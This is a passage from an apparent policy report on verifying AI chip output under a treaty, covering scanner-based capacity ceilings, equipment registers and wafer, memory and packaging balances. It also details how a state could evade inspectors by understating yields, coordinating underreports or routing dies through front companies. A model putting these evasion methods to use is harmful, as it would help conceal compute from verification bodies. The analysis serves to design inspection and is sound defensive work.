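For scanners alone, the capacity formula given earlier puts the number of wafers a fab can make in a month at

$$W = \frac{n \, r \, H \, u}{e}$$

where $n$, $r$ and $H$ are again the number of machines, their hourly speed and the hours in the month, $u$ is the share of that time spent on production wafers and $e$ the number of exposures each wafer needs. Ten scanners at 200 wafers an hour, working productively for 60% of a 730-hour month, can make 876,000 exposures. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is 43,800 wafers. At 15 exposures, the same machines can make 58,400.

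ASML publishes the speeds of its EUV scanners. Its *Strategic report* rates the NXE:3800E, its main current model, at 220 wafers an hour (the chief executive gives 230 in the same document) and the older NXE:3600D at 160. The trade journalist van Gerven reports that both ratings assume a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the light energy that reaches the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and a higher dose slows the machine. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists at least 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules but only 135 at another setting. Chipmakers choose their own doses and rarely publish them.

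Analysts have estimated the number of exposures for TSMC's main processes. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimates about 25 exposures for the first 3 nm version, N3B, and 19 for the simpler N3E. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, gives the same two figures, citing China Renaissance and SemiAnalysis. With the 60% productive share kept as an assumption, ten scanners could make these numbers of wafers a month:

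| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Ten NXE:3600D | Ten NXE:3800E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (N5) | 14 | 50,100 | 68,800 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 19 | 36,900 | 50,700 |
| 3 nm (N3B) | 25 | 28,000 | 38,500 |

Ten EUV scanners could support anywhere from 28,000 to 69,000 wafers a month. Knowing that a fab runs a "3 nm" process isn't enough to estimate its output accurately, since one 3 nm process, N3E, needs about a quarter fewer exposures than another, N3B.

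The productive share is the hardest input to find. EUV machines ran about 75% of the time on average in 2019, or about 85% for customers who accepted fewer updates, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime*. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the new high-NA scanners, whose larger optics print finer patterns, were available 84% of the time in July 2026, and that ASML aimed for 90% by the fourth quarter. But an available scanner may be waiting for wafers, printing tests or redoing a faulty layer.

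SemiAnalysis gave a more cautious estimate in 2021. It expected each 3 nm wafer to need 30 to 35 exposures, and ten EUV machines to produce about 15,000 wafers a month. That is 45,000 to 52,500 exposures per machine each month, or 39% to 45% of what an NXE:3600D could do running nonstop.

### Testing the method on TSMC

TSMC has more EUV scanners than any other company, so it offers the best test. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* reports that TSMC had 130 in mid-2024, or 56% of the world's total, and puts the current number at around 200. ASML's sales suggest that 200 is too high, because TSMC would have had to buy all of the roughly 70 EUV scanners ASML sold between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* dates the 56% share to 2023. Even if TSMC already had 130 scanners at the end of that year, it would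 have needed to buy three-quarters of the 92 sold by the end of 2025 to reach 200. If it kept buying 56% of them, it had 170 to 180 at the end of 2025 and an average of about 160 during the year.

A fleet of 160 scanners, each exposing 160 wafers an hour and productive 60% of the time, could make about 135 million exposures in a year. If half of TSMC's advanced wafers were N5 and half N3E, the average wafer would need 16.5 exposures, and the scanners could have produced 8.2 million wafers in 2025.

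TSMC does not publish its capacity for each node. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.8 million wafers of 3 to 5 nm logic were made worldwide. TSMC's share of around 90% suggests that TSMC made about 3.4 million of them. The tool-based estimate is 2.4 times that. SemiAnalysis's slower rate would give 5.2 to 6.1 million wafers, still 50% to 80% too many. The blog Live in the Future assumes 1.4 million exposures per scanner each year, about four times what Epoch AI's wafer figure implies.

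Some of the gap has innocent explanations. Some of TSMC's scanners are in research lines and others have only just arrived. heise online's *Lithography systems* notes that chips from a new line reach shops more than a year after a scanner is delivered. TSMC also uses EUV for its new 2 nm process and for some wafers in its 7 nm family, which Epoch AI's figure leaves out. The finest layers probably need a higher dose than the one in ASML's ratings.

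A simple scanner count therefore sets a ceiling on output. The ceiling is useful for judging breakout but much less useful for catching a plant that under-reports. If TSMC declared 3.4 million wafers and the ceiling was 8.2 million, it could secretly make twice the declared number and still be under the ceiling.

Scanner records would narrow the gap. Scanners log the wafers they expose, and ASML has reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on high-NA systems by the end of 2025. Inspectors could read each scanner's counter and compare the total with the exposures that the declared wafers need. Suppose the counters at a plant show 900,000 exposures in a month, and the plant declares 40,000 N3E wafers, which need 19 exposures each, or 760,000 in total. If tests and repeated layers normally take 8% of exposures, or 72,000, the remaining 68,000 are unexplained, enough for about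 3,600 undeclared N3E wafers.

Counting the scanners would not take long, even at a very large plant. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* describes a fab that finishes about 100,000 wafers a month. Making that many N3E wafers would take about 20 NXE:3800E scanners in theory, or about 65 at the rate TSMC's fleet seems to achieve.

### Fabs that use only DUV scanners

A fab can reach 7 nm without EUV by printing its finest layers several times with immersion scanners. Cutress (2020) reports in *TSMC* that DUV scanners process up to 275 wafers an hour, and estimates that one EUV layer replaces three or four DUV layers.

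TSMC's first EUV process, a 7 nm version called N7+, probably used about five EUV layers, since N5 used three times as many, according to WikiChip. Without EUV, those five layers would need 15 to 20 DUV exposures. Ten immersion scanners with a 60% productive share could make 1.2 million exposures a month. If the other fine layers need another 20 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 30,000 to 34,000 wafers a month. If they need only 10, it is enough for 40,000 to 48,000.

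The number of DUV exposures needed to replace EUV rises quickly at smaller nodes. Replacing N5's 14 EUV layers would take 42 to 56 DUV exposures. With the same 20 DUV exposures for the other layers, the ten scanners could make only 16,000 to 19,000 wafers a month. Inspectors who knew which immersion scanners a fab had but not which process it ran could misestimate its output by a factor of two.

Immersion scanners are also a weaker indicator of AI chip output than EUV scanners. They print layers for many older chips as well, and ASML sells far more of them: 38 in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 9 EUV scanners (Fudzilla, 2025). A verification body would have to know which production line each immersion scanner serves. This matters most for China, which has a large stock of them.

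### Etchers and bonders

Scanners are a poor guide to HBM output because they also print ordinary DRAM. HBM differs in requiring etchers to make the through-silicon vias and bonders to stack the dies.

Each HBM wafer goes through the deep etching step once, so the scanner formula still applies, with $e$ equal to 1. If an etching chamber processes 10 wafers an hour and is productive 60% of the time, it could etch 4,380 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 520 memory dies of the size used in a B300, so one chamber could supply dies for about 190,000 twelve-die stacks a month, enough for 23,700 B300s, before losses to defects. Makers of image sensors and silicon interposers use similar etchers, so an etcher is evidence of HBM production only in a plant that also handles DRAM.

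Bonder output can be estimated in the same way, using dies per stack in place of exposures per wafer. If a bonder places 300 dies an hour, 100 of them working productively 60% of the time could build about 1.1 million twelve-die stacks a month, or a quarter fewer sixteen-die stacks. Output also depends on how the dies are joined. Some makers heat and press each die into place, while SK hynix positions the dies and then melts all the joints together, which takes less bonder time per die.

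Packaging plants use bonders to put processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer, but they need far fewer than memory plants do. A B300 requires 96 placements to stack its memory and only ten to package it. A packaging plant could hide a few extra bonders much more easily than a memory plant could hide the hundreds it would need for the same number of chips. Several companies sell bonders, including Hanmi, Besi and ASMPT, and the machines are small enough to move by truck.

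Packaging plants also need lithography to print the interposer's wiring. ASML shipped its first scanner for this work, the XT:260, in 2025, and claims up to four times the productivity of existing machines. At that rate, one XT:260 could replace four older machines, so a falling machine count would not show that a plant's capacity had fallen.

Market data may give a better estimate of packaging capacity than tools do. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* uses analysts' figures of 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, a spread of about 15%. But the analysts may have drawn on the same suppliers, so the uncertainty could be larger than this range.

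### What a count can miss

A fab's capacity depends on the speed of its scanners as well as their number. ASML (2025) told investors that its leading customers would add about 30% more EUV capacity that year with about the same number of new systems as in 2024, because the new model was faster. Upgrades can also raise capacity without new machines by speeding up scanners already in use. ASML first shipped the NXE:3800E at 195 wafers an hour and offered an upgrade to 220, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. ASML (2023) also showed an NXE:3600D running at 185 wafers an hour, 16% above its rating. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, some owners reportedly upgrade older DUV machines through the grey market. ASML's records would not include that work.

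Skill makes a large difference too. TSMC estimated in 2020 that it had about half the world's EUV machines but made about 60% of all EUV wafers. By those figures, it got 1.5 times as many wafers from each machine as its rivals did. TSMC later said it had doubled each machine's daily output between 2019 and 2023 by adjusting the dose and the coating. A verification body that applied TSMC's productivity to Samsung or Intel would overestimate what they could make. A rival that caught up could raise its output by half without buying more machines.

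High-NA scanners will complicate the formula further. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found one high-NA exposure could replace three ordinary EUV exposures for some layers. A fab that installs a few high-NA scanners can process more wafers on its other scanners, so inspectors need the number of exposures for each type of machine.

Scanner counts can be used to check a plant's total wafer output, but not which chips it makes. Memory makers are using EUV for more DRAM layers, so an EUV scanner isn't necessarily printing logic chips. The share of wafers that goes to AI has to come from the declared product mix.

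Old machines are a problem because most of them stay in use. ASML says about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s. Owners often sell machines they no longer need. ASML sold six used systems in the third quarter of 2025 and nine in the quarter before (ASML, 2025), but owners can also sell directly to one another. A state could also buy scanners before an agreement starts and keep them in crates until it wanted to expand production.

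Scanners made and used in the same country do not appear in foreign delivery records. China has a lithography company, SMEE, whose machines are far less advanced than ASML's. If such machines improved, a register that relied on Dutch and Japanese suppliers would miss them, and inspectors would need access to the factories that build scanners. The IAEA's surveillance of Iran's centrifuge workshops is a precedent.

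### How a tool register would work

A tool register is needed because machines can go missing. It would list each important chipmaking machine by serial number and track it from factory to scrapyard. Even one missing EUV scanner could matter, because at the rate TSMC's fleet seems to achieve, it could print about 18,500 N3E wafers a year, enough for 3.4 million H100-equivalents if all the wafers were used for Rubin chips. The owner would still need the rest of a fab, plus memory and packaging, but these could come from plants that look normal.

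A register works best when two parties report every event separately, because a lie then requires both of them to cooperate. The deadlines here are illustrative:

| Event | The machine's owner reports | The toolmaker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement starts | Every machine, including those in storage, with serial number and location | Every machine delivered, with its buyer and last known location |
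| Sale or move | 60 days' notice, with the old and new addresses | Sale, serial number and delivery date |
| Installation | Arrival within 14 days and the line it will serve | Tested speed at a stated dose |
| Upgrade | New speed within 30 days | Parts and software supplied |
| Every quarter | Exposures made by each scanner | Service visits and major parts replaced |
| Scrapping | 60 days' notice, so that inspectors can attend | Parts taken back |

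A machine should stay on the register until inspectors have seen it destroyed, much like the MIRI draft's rule for broken AI chips. If an owner reported a scanner as scrapped but its maker kept sending parts to the same address, the owner would have to explain the shipments.

ASML's published accounts provide a check on the whole register. If the parties together reported 46 new EUV scanners in a year when ASML sold 48, two would be unaccounted for, unless they were still in transit or ASML had booked the sales before delivery. Hiding a sale would also mean falsifying accounts that auditors examine and investors rely on.

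ASML, however, would have to disclose much more about each machine than it does today. It publishes the number of machines sold each quarter by type and the share of sales going to each region, but not the delivery dates of its orders, as heise online notes. The register would need the buyer, site, configuration and service history of every EUV and immersion scanner, and Nikon would have to provide the same details for its scanners. Service records are probably the most sensitive, because they show how heavily each customer uses its machines. Makers of etchers and bonders, such as Lam Research and Hanmi, could report less often and only on models suited to HBM or AI packaging.

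Governments already collect some of this information. The Netherlands requires a licence to export immersion scanners and, since January 2025, certain measuring and inspection machines. The European Union extended the scanner requirement to all its members in November 2025. But licence files cover only exports, so they would miss sales inside the European Union, and they contain little information about what happens to a machine after it arrives.

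Treaty proposals have focused more on chips than on the tools used to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two would control exports of fab equipment. They argue that tracking this equipment would become more valuable as dangerous AI needs less computing power, because smaller and simpler secret fabs would then be worth building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates controls on equipment and materials as medium in readiness, because they would take significant effort to implement, and rates watching for new fabs as high.

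It would be easier to start soon, before there are more machines. ASML had planned to raise its production capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, for a total increase of about 70% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). A new scanner takes more than a year to contribute to finished chips, so the delivery records would also give the verification body early warning of growth in a state's chip output. But the Netherlands and Japan would have to join the agreement, or find another way to compel their companies to report, since the United States and China can't order ASML or Nikon to disclose their records.

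## Balancing wafers, memory and packages

Scanner counts put an upper limit on how many wafers a fab could have made, but inspectors can't tell from them how many became AI chips. They can estimate that better by comparing the declarations of fabs, memory plants and packaging plants. Every B300 contains two processor dies, eight HBM stacks and one interposer, so a state that hides chips at one plant will usually create a mismatch with what another plant declares.

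### From components to chips

Epoch AI uses three formulas to estimate the components that a given number of finished chips ("units") must have used:

$$\text{logic wafers} = \frac{\text{units}}{\text{dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

$$\text{packaging wafers} = \frac{\text{units}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

$$\text{HBM} = \frac{\text{units} \times \text{memory per chip} \times \text{price}}{\text{packaging yield}}$$

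Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package wastes its dies and memory as well as its interposer. In its cost estimate for the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, Epoch AI assumes that these parts are unrecoverable.

The number of dies per wafer depends on the die's size and on how much of the wafer's edge is unusable. Epoch AI assumes that 3 mm of the edge is unusable, which cuts the number of 800 mm² dies from about 65 to 62. Each B300 uses two dies, so a wafer holds 31 pairs. Inspectors could count the dies on one wafer instead of estimating, because the fab prints the same layout on every wafer of a product.

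Die yield falls as dies get larger. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without one is

$$y_d = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.045 defects per square centimetre, 70% of dies measuring 8 cm² would be free of defects, compared with 96% of dies measuring 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor.

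The number of packages per packaging wafer depends on the size of the interposer. A wafer holds about 12 packages at the 2,800 mm² assumed earlier for a B300. Packaging yield depends on the version of CoWoS. Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges and started with lower yields. Most other AI chips use CoWoS-S, a mature version with a single silicon interposer.

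Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because memory companies publish revenue but not stack counts. It prices the newest memory in the B200 at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, and that range adds an error that a declaration could avoid by counting stacks.

| Input | Published range | Value used for the B300 below |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per logic wafer | Follows from die size, with 3 mm lost at the edge | 62, or 31 pairs |
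| Die yield | 50% to 85% at advanced nodes; 40% to 70% for the B200 | 70% |
| Packages per packaging wafer | Follows from interposer size | 12 |
| Packaging yield | 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S; 65% to 95% for the B200 | 95% |
| HBM per chip | 288 GB | 8 stacks |

The packaging range for the B200 is probably out of date. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) put TSMC's CoWoS yields above 98% in May.

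### A worked quarter

A verification body would use the formulas in reverse, to calculate the number of chips from the declared components. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, and this example uses a similar scale. Suppose that in one quarter a fab declares 28,000 finished wafers of B300 dies, memory companies declare 4.6 million stacks delivered for the B300, and a packaging plant declares 50,000 wafers used for the B300. Assume for now that nobody held any stock at the start of the quarter.

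| Declared | Calculation | B300s it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 logic wafers | 28,000 × 31 × 0.70 × 0.95 | 577,000 |
| 4.6 million HBM stacks | 4,600,000 ÷ 8 × 0.95 | 546,000 |
| 50,000 packaging wafers | 50,000 × 12 × 0.95 | 570,000 |

The plants could have made at most 546,000 B300s, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, before running out of memory. A declaration of 541,000 finished chips from the packaging plant would be consistent with that limit, but if the plant declared 560,000, at least one declaration would have to be wrong.

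Inspectors can also count the leftover dies. The memory was enough to assemble 575,000 packages, 5% of which failed. The fab made enough good dies for 607,600 packages, so about 65,000 dies should be in storage. If inspectors can't find them, somebody may have packaged them elsewhere.

Memory won't always be the tightest input. According to Epoch AI, the four largest US designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 84% by the end of 2025. Their share of HBM supply rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Anyone cheating on the agreement would have struggled to find spare packaging capacity in early 2025 and spare memory by the end of the year.

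The balance has to be done separately for each chip model, because an H100 needs one die and a B300 needs two. Otherwise, an operator could hide B300s by declaring some of the packaging wafers as H100 wafers, which hold about twice as many packages.

### Lags and unfinished chips

Epoch AI estimates that a chip is sold ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished and eight weeks after packaging starts, so most of the dies, memory and packages in one quarter's sales date from the quarter before. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, 10/13 of the logic wafers (77%) come from the previous quarter and 3/13 from the same one. For HBM and packaging, Epoch AI uses shares of two-thirds and one-third.

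Ignoring these lags would produce false alarms, especially when a new chip is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 215,000 B300s in the second quarter of 2025 and 541,000 in the third. The fab should therefore have finished dies during the second quarter for

$$\tfrac{3}{13} \times 215{,}000 + \tfrac{10}{13} \times 541{,}000 \approx 466{,}000$$

B300s, and the packaging plant should have started about 432,000. An inspector who compared the second quarter's wafers with the same quarter's sales would think more than half the chips were missing.

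The lags are uncertain. Epoch AI gives ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 8 to 16 for HBM and 6 to 10 for packaging. Its central estimate for logic is 16 weeks in an analysis of supply constraints, 12 in its FAQ and 10 in its latest method. These estimates may differ partly because they start from different points, as the ten-week lag is measured from the completed wafer. CoWoS capacity roughly doubled during 2025, and at that rate of growth a six-week error in the lag changes the expected number of wafers by about 8%.

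A verification body could replace assumed lags with counts of what is in each plant. The number of packages that a plant could have assembled in a quarter is limited by

$$A \le \min\left(\frac{D_0 + D - D_1}{2},\ \frac{M_0 + M - M_1}{8},\ 12V\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of good dies delivered, $M$ the number of HBM stacks delivered and $V$ the number of packaging wafers used. $D_0$ and $M_0$ are the opening stocks and $D_1$ and $M_1$ the closing stocks, including anything in transit. The number of finished chips is then

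$$F = P_0 + A - P_1 - R$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the packages in progress at the start and end, and $R$ the packages that failed.

Opening stocks can be large enough to change the result. If the plant began the quarter with 400,000 undeclared memory stacks, it could build 50,000 packages that could not be traced to any recorded delivery. The first stocktaking under an agreement therefore has to cover memory and dies as well as wafers in the fab.

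Work in progress is larger still. A plant that finishes 546,000 chips a quarter, each spending about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and testing, has roughly 336,000 in progress. Miscounting those by 10% would shift the quarter's balance by 34,000 chips, or 6%. Over a year, the same miscount would be only 1.5% of output, since the number in progress doesn't grow with the length of the period. The verification body should therefore draw firm conclusions from annual balances and treat a quarterly discrepancy as a reason to ask questions. Epoch AI also trusts its annual estimates more than its quarterly ones.

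Outsiders have to estimate how far along the unfinished chips are. Epoch AI estimates that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished stock had reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%, while its earlier analysis assumed 50%. For a stock of 336,000 chips, the difference between 50% and 70% is more than half a million HBM stacks. The plant's own records would show the actual share.

Counting chips when they pass their final test, rather than when they are sold, also captures large unsold stocks that sales figures would miss. US restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia unable to sell 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s, a weaker chip designed for China. At the end of that year, Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 unsold H200s, each with the same 8-bit speed as an H100.

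### Yield as a hiding place

Chip designers worried about false yield reports before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Tehranipoor (2018), in *Hardware Metering*, a lecture on controlling how many chips a foundry makes, points out that a fab "could claim low yield" and that the chip's designer has no way to verify it. The fab could then sell the extra chips itself. A state could also understate its yield to hide chips from inspectors.

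Suppose the fab in the worked quarter declares a yield of 70% but achieves 75%. Its 28,000 wafers hold 1,736,000 dies. The fab declares 1,215,200 good dies but makes 1,302,000, about 7% more. The 86,800 hidden dies are enough for 43,400 packages, of which about 41,000 would work. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents each quarter, ten times the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect.

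Yields on the fab's other products would change too little for anyone to confidently detect a cheat. Under the random-defect model, a yield of 75% on an 8 cm² die implies 96.5% on a 1 cm² die, while 70% on the larger die implies 95.6% on the smaller one.

The fab could get the same surplus by reporting some AI wafers as wafers for phone chips. Making 7% more B300 dies would take about 2,000 extra wafers, or 0.2% of the wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made at 3 to 5 nm in the third quarter of 2025.

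But the hidden dies are useless without memory and packaging. To turn them into B300s, the state would need about 347,000 more HBM stacks, worth some $190 million, and 3,600 more packaging wafers. These amounts are 7% to 8% of what the memory and packaging plants declared. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron would have to leave the stacks out of its declaration, and the packaging plant would have to hide its work. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching each of the three companies, independently of the others, the scheme would go undetected one time in eight.

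A false packaging yield is more dangerous because one plant can use it to hide complete chips. In the example quarter, the plant assembles 575,000 packages and 95% pass. If it declares that only 90% passed, it can remove 28,750 working B300s, about 72,000 H100-equivalents. The fab's die count, the memory companies' stack counts and the packaging plant's wafer count would all be correct, and the missing components would appear to be in the scrap.

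A declarer has the most room to falsely understate yield when a packaging process is new. At yields of 65% to 95%, Epoch AI's range for the B200, the same 575,000 packages would give between 374,000 and 546,000 chips. For a mature process with a real yield of 98%, claiming 90% would look odd, and claiming 97% would hide only about 6,000 chips.

Counting failed packages is the best defence. A plant that declares 10% failures should have 57,500 failed packages, but this one would have only 28,750. The earlier sample declaration keeps failures listed until somebody certifies their destruction, and that rule matters more for packages than for dies. An operator could try to fill the gap with fake packages made from defective dies and memory, but these would use packaging wafers that the plant also has to account for.

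Memory plants could also misreport their yields. A twelve-die stack fails if any of its layers fails, so small differences in layer yield compound. If 99% of layers succeed, 89% of stacks work, and if 99.5% succeed, 94% do. A memory company that understated its success at each layer by half a percentage point would have about 6% more good stacks than it declared, close to what the fab with the false yield needs. Counting base dies wouldn't expose this, because failed stacks use them too, so inspectors would again have to examine the scrap.

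### When the plants don't check one another

If one government controls all three plants, it can order them to underreport by the same percentage. If the fab understates its good dies, the memory plant its stacks and the packaging plant its wafers, all by 7%, every formula still balances, because the formulas check only whether the three quantities are in the right proportion to each other. Detecting this requires a figure that the state doesn't supply, such as the number of scanners from their makers' records or inspectors' own counts.

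The supply chain for Nvidia's chips is better protected, although the three declarations aren't all independent. TSMC makes the logic wafers and also does the packaging, so it could coordinate two of the declarations, leaving only the memory companies as an outside check. Samsung makes logic dies, HBM and advanced packages, so chips made entirely by Samsung would have no such check. The verification body should ask for independent evidence about those chips, even though South Korea has no obvious reason to cheat.

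China is building a chip supply chain in which every company answers to the same government. Its fabs also show how a material balance can fail when a plant's boundary is drawn in the wrong place. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, making them effectively one fab, although US rules treat them as separate and sanction only one. If an agreement also treated them as separate, wafers could start in one building's accounts and finish in the other's. A declaration should treat buildings joined this way as a single plant, with one opening stock and one closing stock.

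Even when different companies make the dies, memory and packages, the balance works only if the parts go to declared plants. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC could have correctly reported all the wafers and yields for those chips. Samsung's reported HBM exports to China in December 2024 would have supplied the memory for a similar number of Huawei's chips. Under an agreement, the verification body would have seen dies and memory leave declared plants, but no plant declaring matching packages. Shipping records need to name the packaging plant that receives the dies, because the customer's name can be false.

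Without access to declarations, Epoch AI could not match 36% of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion, to the four US designers. The unmatched share fell to 15% the next quarter, after US controls took effect. Epoch AI warns that unmatched supply can also come from unused capacity, designers it doesn't track or errors in its model. Declarations of where each stack went would distinguish between these explanations.

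A state that stockpiled HBM before the agreement could also pair it with hidden dies until the stock ran out. Some AI chips use no HBM, so memory declarations provide no check on them.

### How large the errors are

Outsiders' uncertainty about yield is far larger than the error in nuclear accounting. Epoch AI models the B200's die yield as a triangular distribution from 40% to 70%, with a most likely value of 60%. Its standard deviation is 11% of the mean, about 55 times the 0.2% that the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant. Epoch AI's estimate of B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 is about as uncertain, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10%.

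However, the two errors have different causes. The nuclear error comes from weighing and sampling, whereas a fab's operator knows the yield almost exactly because test machines check each die and record the result. Inspectors can therefore remove most of the 11% error by getting access to records and scrap, while reducing the uranium error would require better scales. It is difficult, though, to make sure that the operator hasn't altered the records.

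The natural place to start is with the logs from test machines, which are commonly saved in an industry format called STDF. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) explains that STDF files contain the number of good parts on each wafer, the category into which the machine sorted each chip, and a history of changes to the file. Investigators could use these to find falsified yields or missing dies. However, the paper is mainly concerned with dishonest employees, and a government that controls the whole fab could rewrite the software that keeps the history. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to face states willing to spend billions on evading it, so the logs would need to be supported by physical evidence.

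Wafer maps show which dies on each wafer passed. They are harder to fake than a single yield percentage, because real failures tend to cluster, often near the edge, and a fake map has to look plausible beside thousands of others. An operator could still make convincing fakes by taking real maps and marking some good dies as bad.

Inspectors could expose that lie if the fab kept its scrap. The fab in the example declares 520,800 failed dies in the quarter, but one in six of them is good. If the operator has removed the good dies, the scrap is 86,800 dies short. If it has left them in, 17 dies picked at random would have a 95% chance of including a good one. The quarter's rejects weigh only about 750 kg, so the fab could easily store them. Inspectors would need a test machine and the designer's test program, and they would have to allow for borderline dies that pass one test and fail the next.

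Serial numbers on dies would make it harder to replace the missing scrap with rejects from undeclared wafers. Many chips carry an electronic chip ID, which the manufacturer burns into tiny fuses during the wafer test. The ID usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, according to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Inspectors could check the ID of each scrapped die against the wafer map. A single working chip from a position the map marked as a failure would prove the declaration false.

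nacicankaya stresses that changing these fuses later would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. That protects the ID against smugglers, but it gives less protection against the fab, which writes the ID in the first place. Tehranipoor notes that a foundry could put the same tag on several chips, and that among millions of chips the chance of finding two that match is small. The odds would be better under an agreement with a full chip inventory, because inspectors who seized a hidden chip could look up its number and find its twin.

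The agreement should also stop the fab from changing its account afterwards. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC keep its records private but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. A fab could publish a fingerprint of its wafer maps each month, before it knew which wafers inspectors would ask to see. It could still falsify the maps before publishing the fingerprint, but it would then have to keep to the false version.

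A more drastic remedy is to stop the fab from learning its own yield. In Secure Split-Test, a scheme Tehranipoor describes, chips leave the fab locked and give scrambled test results. The fab sends these to the designer, who works out which chips passed and issues keys only for those. An agreement could give that role to the verification body, so a hidden die would never switch on. But designers would have to add the lock to each new chip, and *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* reports that the industry has not fully adopted such methods because they require new working practices. A state that designed its own chips could also make some without the lock.

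Combining several of these measures would work better than relying on one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a related problem, tampering with chips during production, and recommends the heaviest checks for the most important chips. Checks on a production balance should prioritize packaging plants, because a plant that reports a falsely low yield can hide complete chips, and inspectors can test the reported yield by counting the failed packages.

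## Linking factory output to chip inventories

The balance of wafers, memory and packages tells inspectors how many AI chips a state's factories made. They can use that number to check the chip inventory, because each of those chips must still exist unless somebody has destroyed it. The total that all owners should declare is

$$H = P - D - F - T$$

where $P$ is the number of chips made, $D$ the number destroyed, $F$ the finished chips still with the factories and chip designers, and $T$ the chips in transit. The sum works in whole chips for a single model, or in H100-equivalents for all models together.

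If owners declare fewer chips than $H$, some chips are missing or somebody has miscounted. If they declare more, two owners may have declared the same chips, or an undeclared factory may be making the extra ones. This comparison would not detect a state that concealed both a factory and all the chips it made.

### The sum at the end of 2025

No state declares any of these quantities today, but rough outside estimates exist. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others.

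These figures are probably H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. According to analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI, Nvidia sold China about 1 million of its weaker H20s in 2024 alone, and Huawei shipped roughly 450,000 Ascends that year. China must therefore have well over 1.12 million chips.

With the total read that way, the sum looks like this:

| Term | Million H100-equivalents |
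|---|---|
| Sold since 2022 | 20.2 |
| Finished but unsold | 0.8 |
| **Made ($P$)** | **21.0** |
| Destroyed or failed ($D$) | 0.5 |
| With factories and designers ($F$) | 0.8 |
| In transit ($T$) | 1.5 |
| **Owners should declare ($H$)** | **18.2** |

The unsold chips appear twice because Epoch AI's total includes only sales. Unsold chips must therefore be added to $P$ before they can be subtracted as $F$.

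The transit figure is the least certain. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia and other suppliers book a sale when they deliver to their first customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chips may start work weeks or months later. Assuming a lag of one quarter, Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, which leaves 4 million in transit. But Epoch AI also reports that the lag at CoreWeave, a large American AI cloud company, had fallen to about five weeks by then. Five weeks of sales at the same rate is 1.5 million, the figure in the table. The two estimates differ by 2.5 million, almost four times Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by that date.

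Some chips that aren't yet running have already reached their owners. CoreWeave probably had about 79,000 GPUs, or 15% of its fleet, waiting for electrical power at the end of 2025. An agreement should make owners declare chips when they arrive, not when they switch them on. Otherwise, owners could hide a stock of chips by reporting them as still in transit.

Nobody publishes a count of failed chips either. If the stock has grown by a factor $g$ each year to reach $N$, and a share $f$ of the chips fails each year, the number of failures so far is about

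$$D \approx \frac{fN}{\ln g}$$

Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that growth rate, an assumed failure rate of 3% a year gives 0.5 million, while rates of 1% and 5% give 0.2 million and 0.8 million. A modest disagreement about reliability therefore changes the result by as much as the smuggling estimate.

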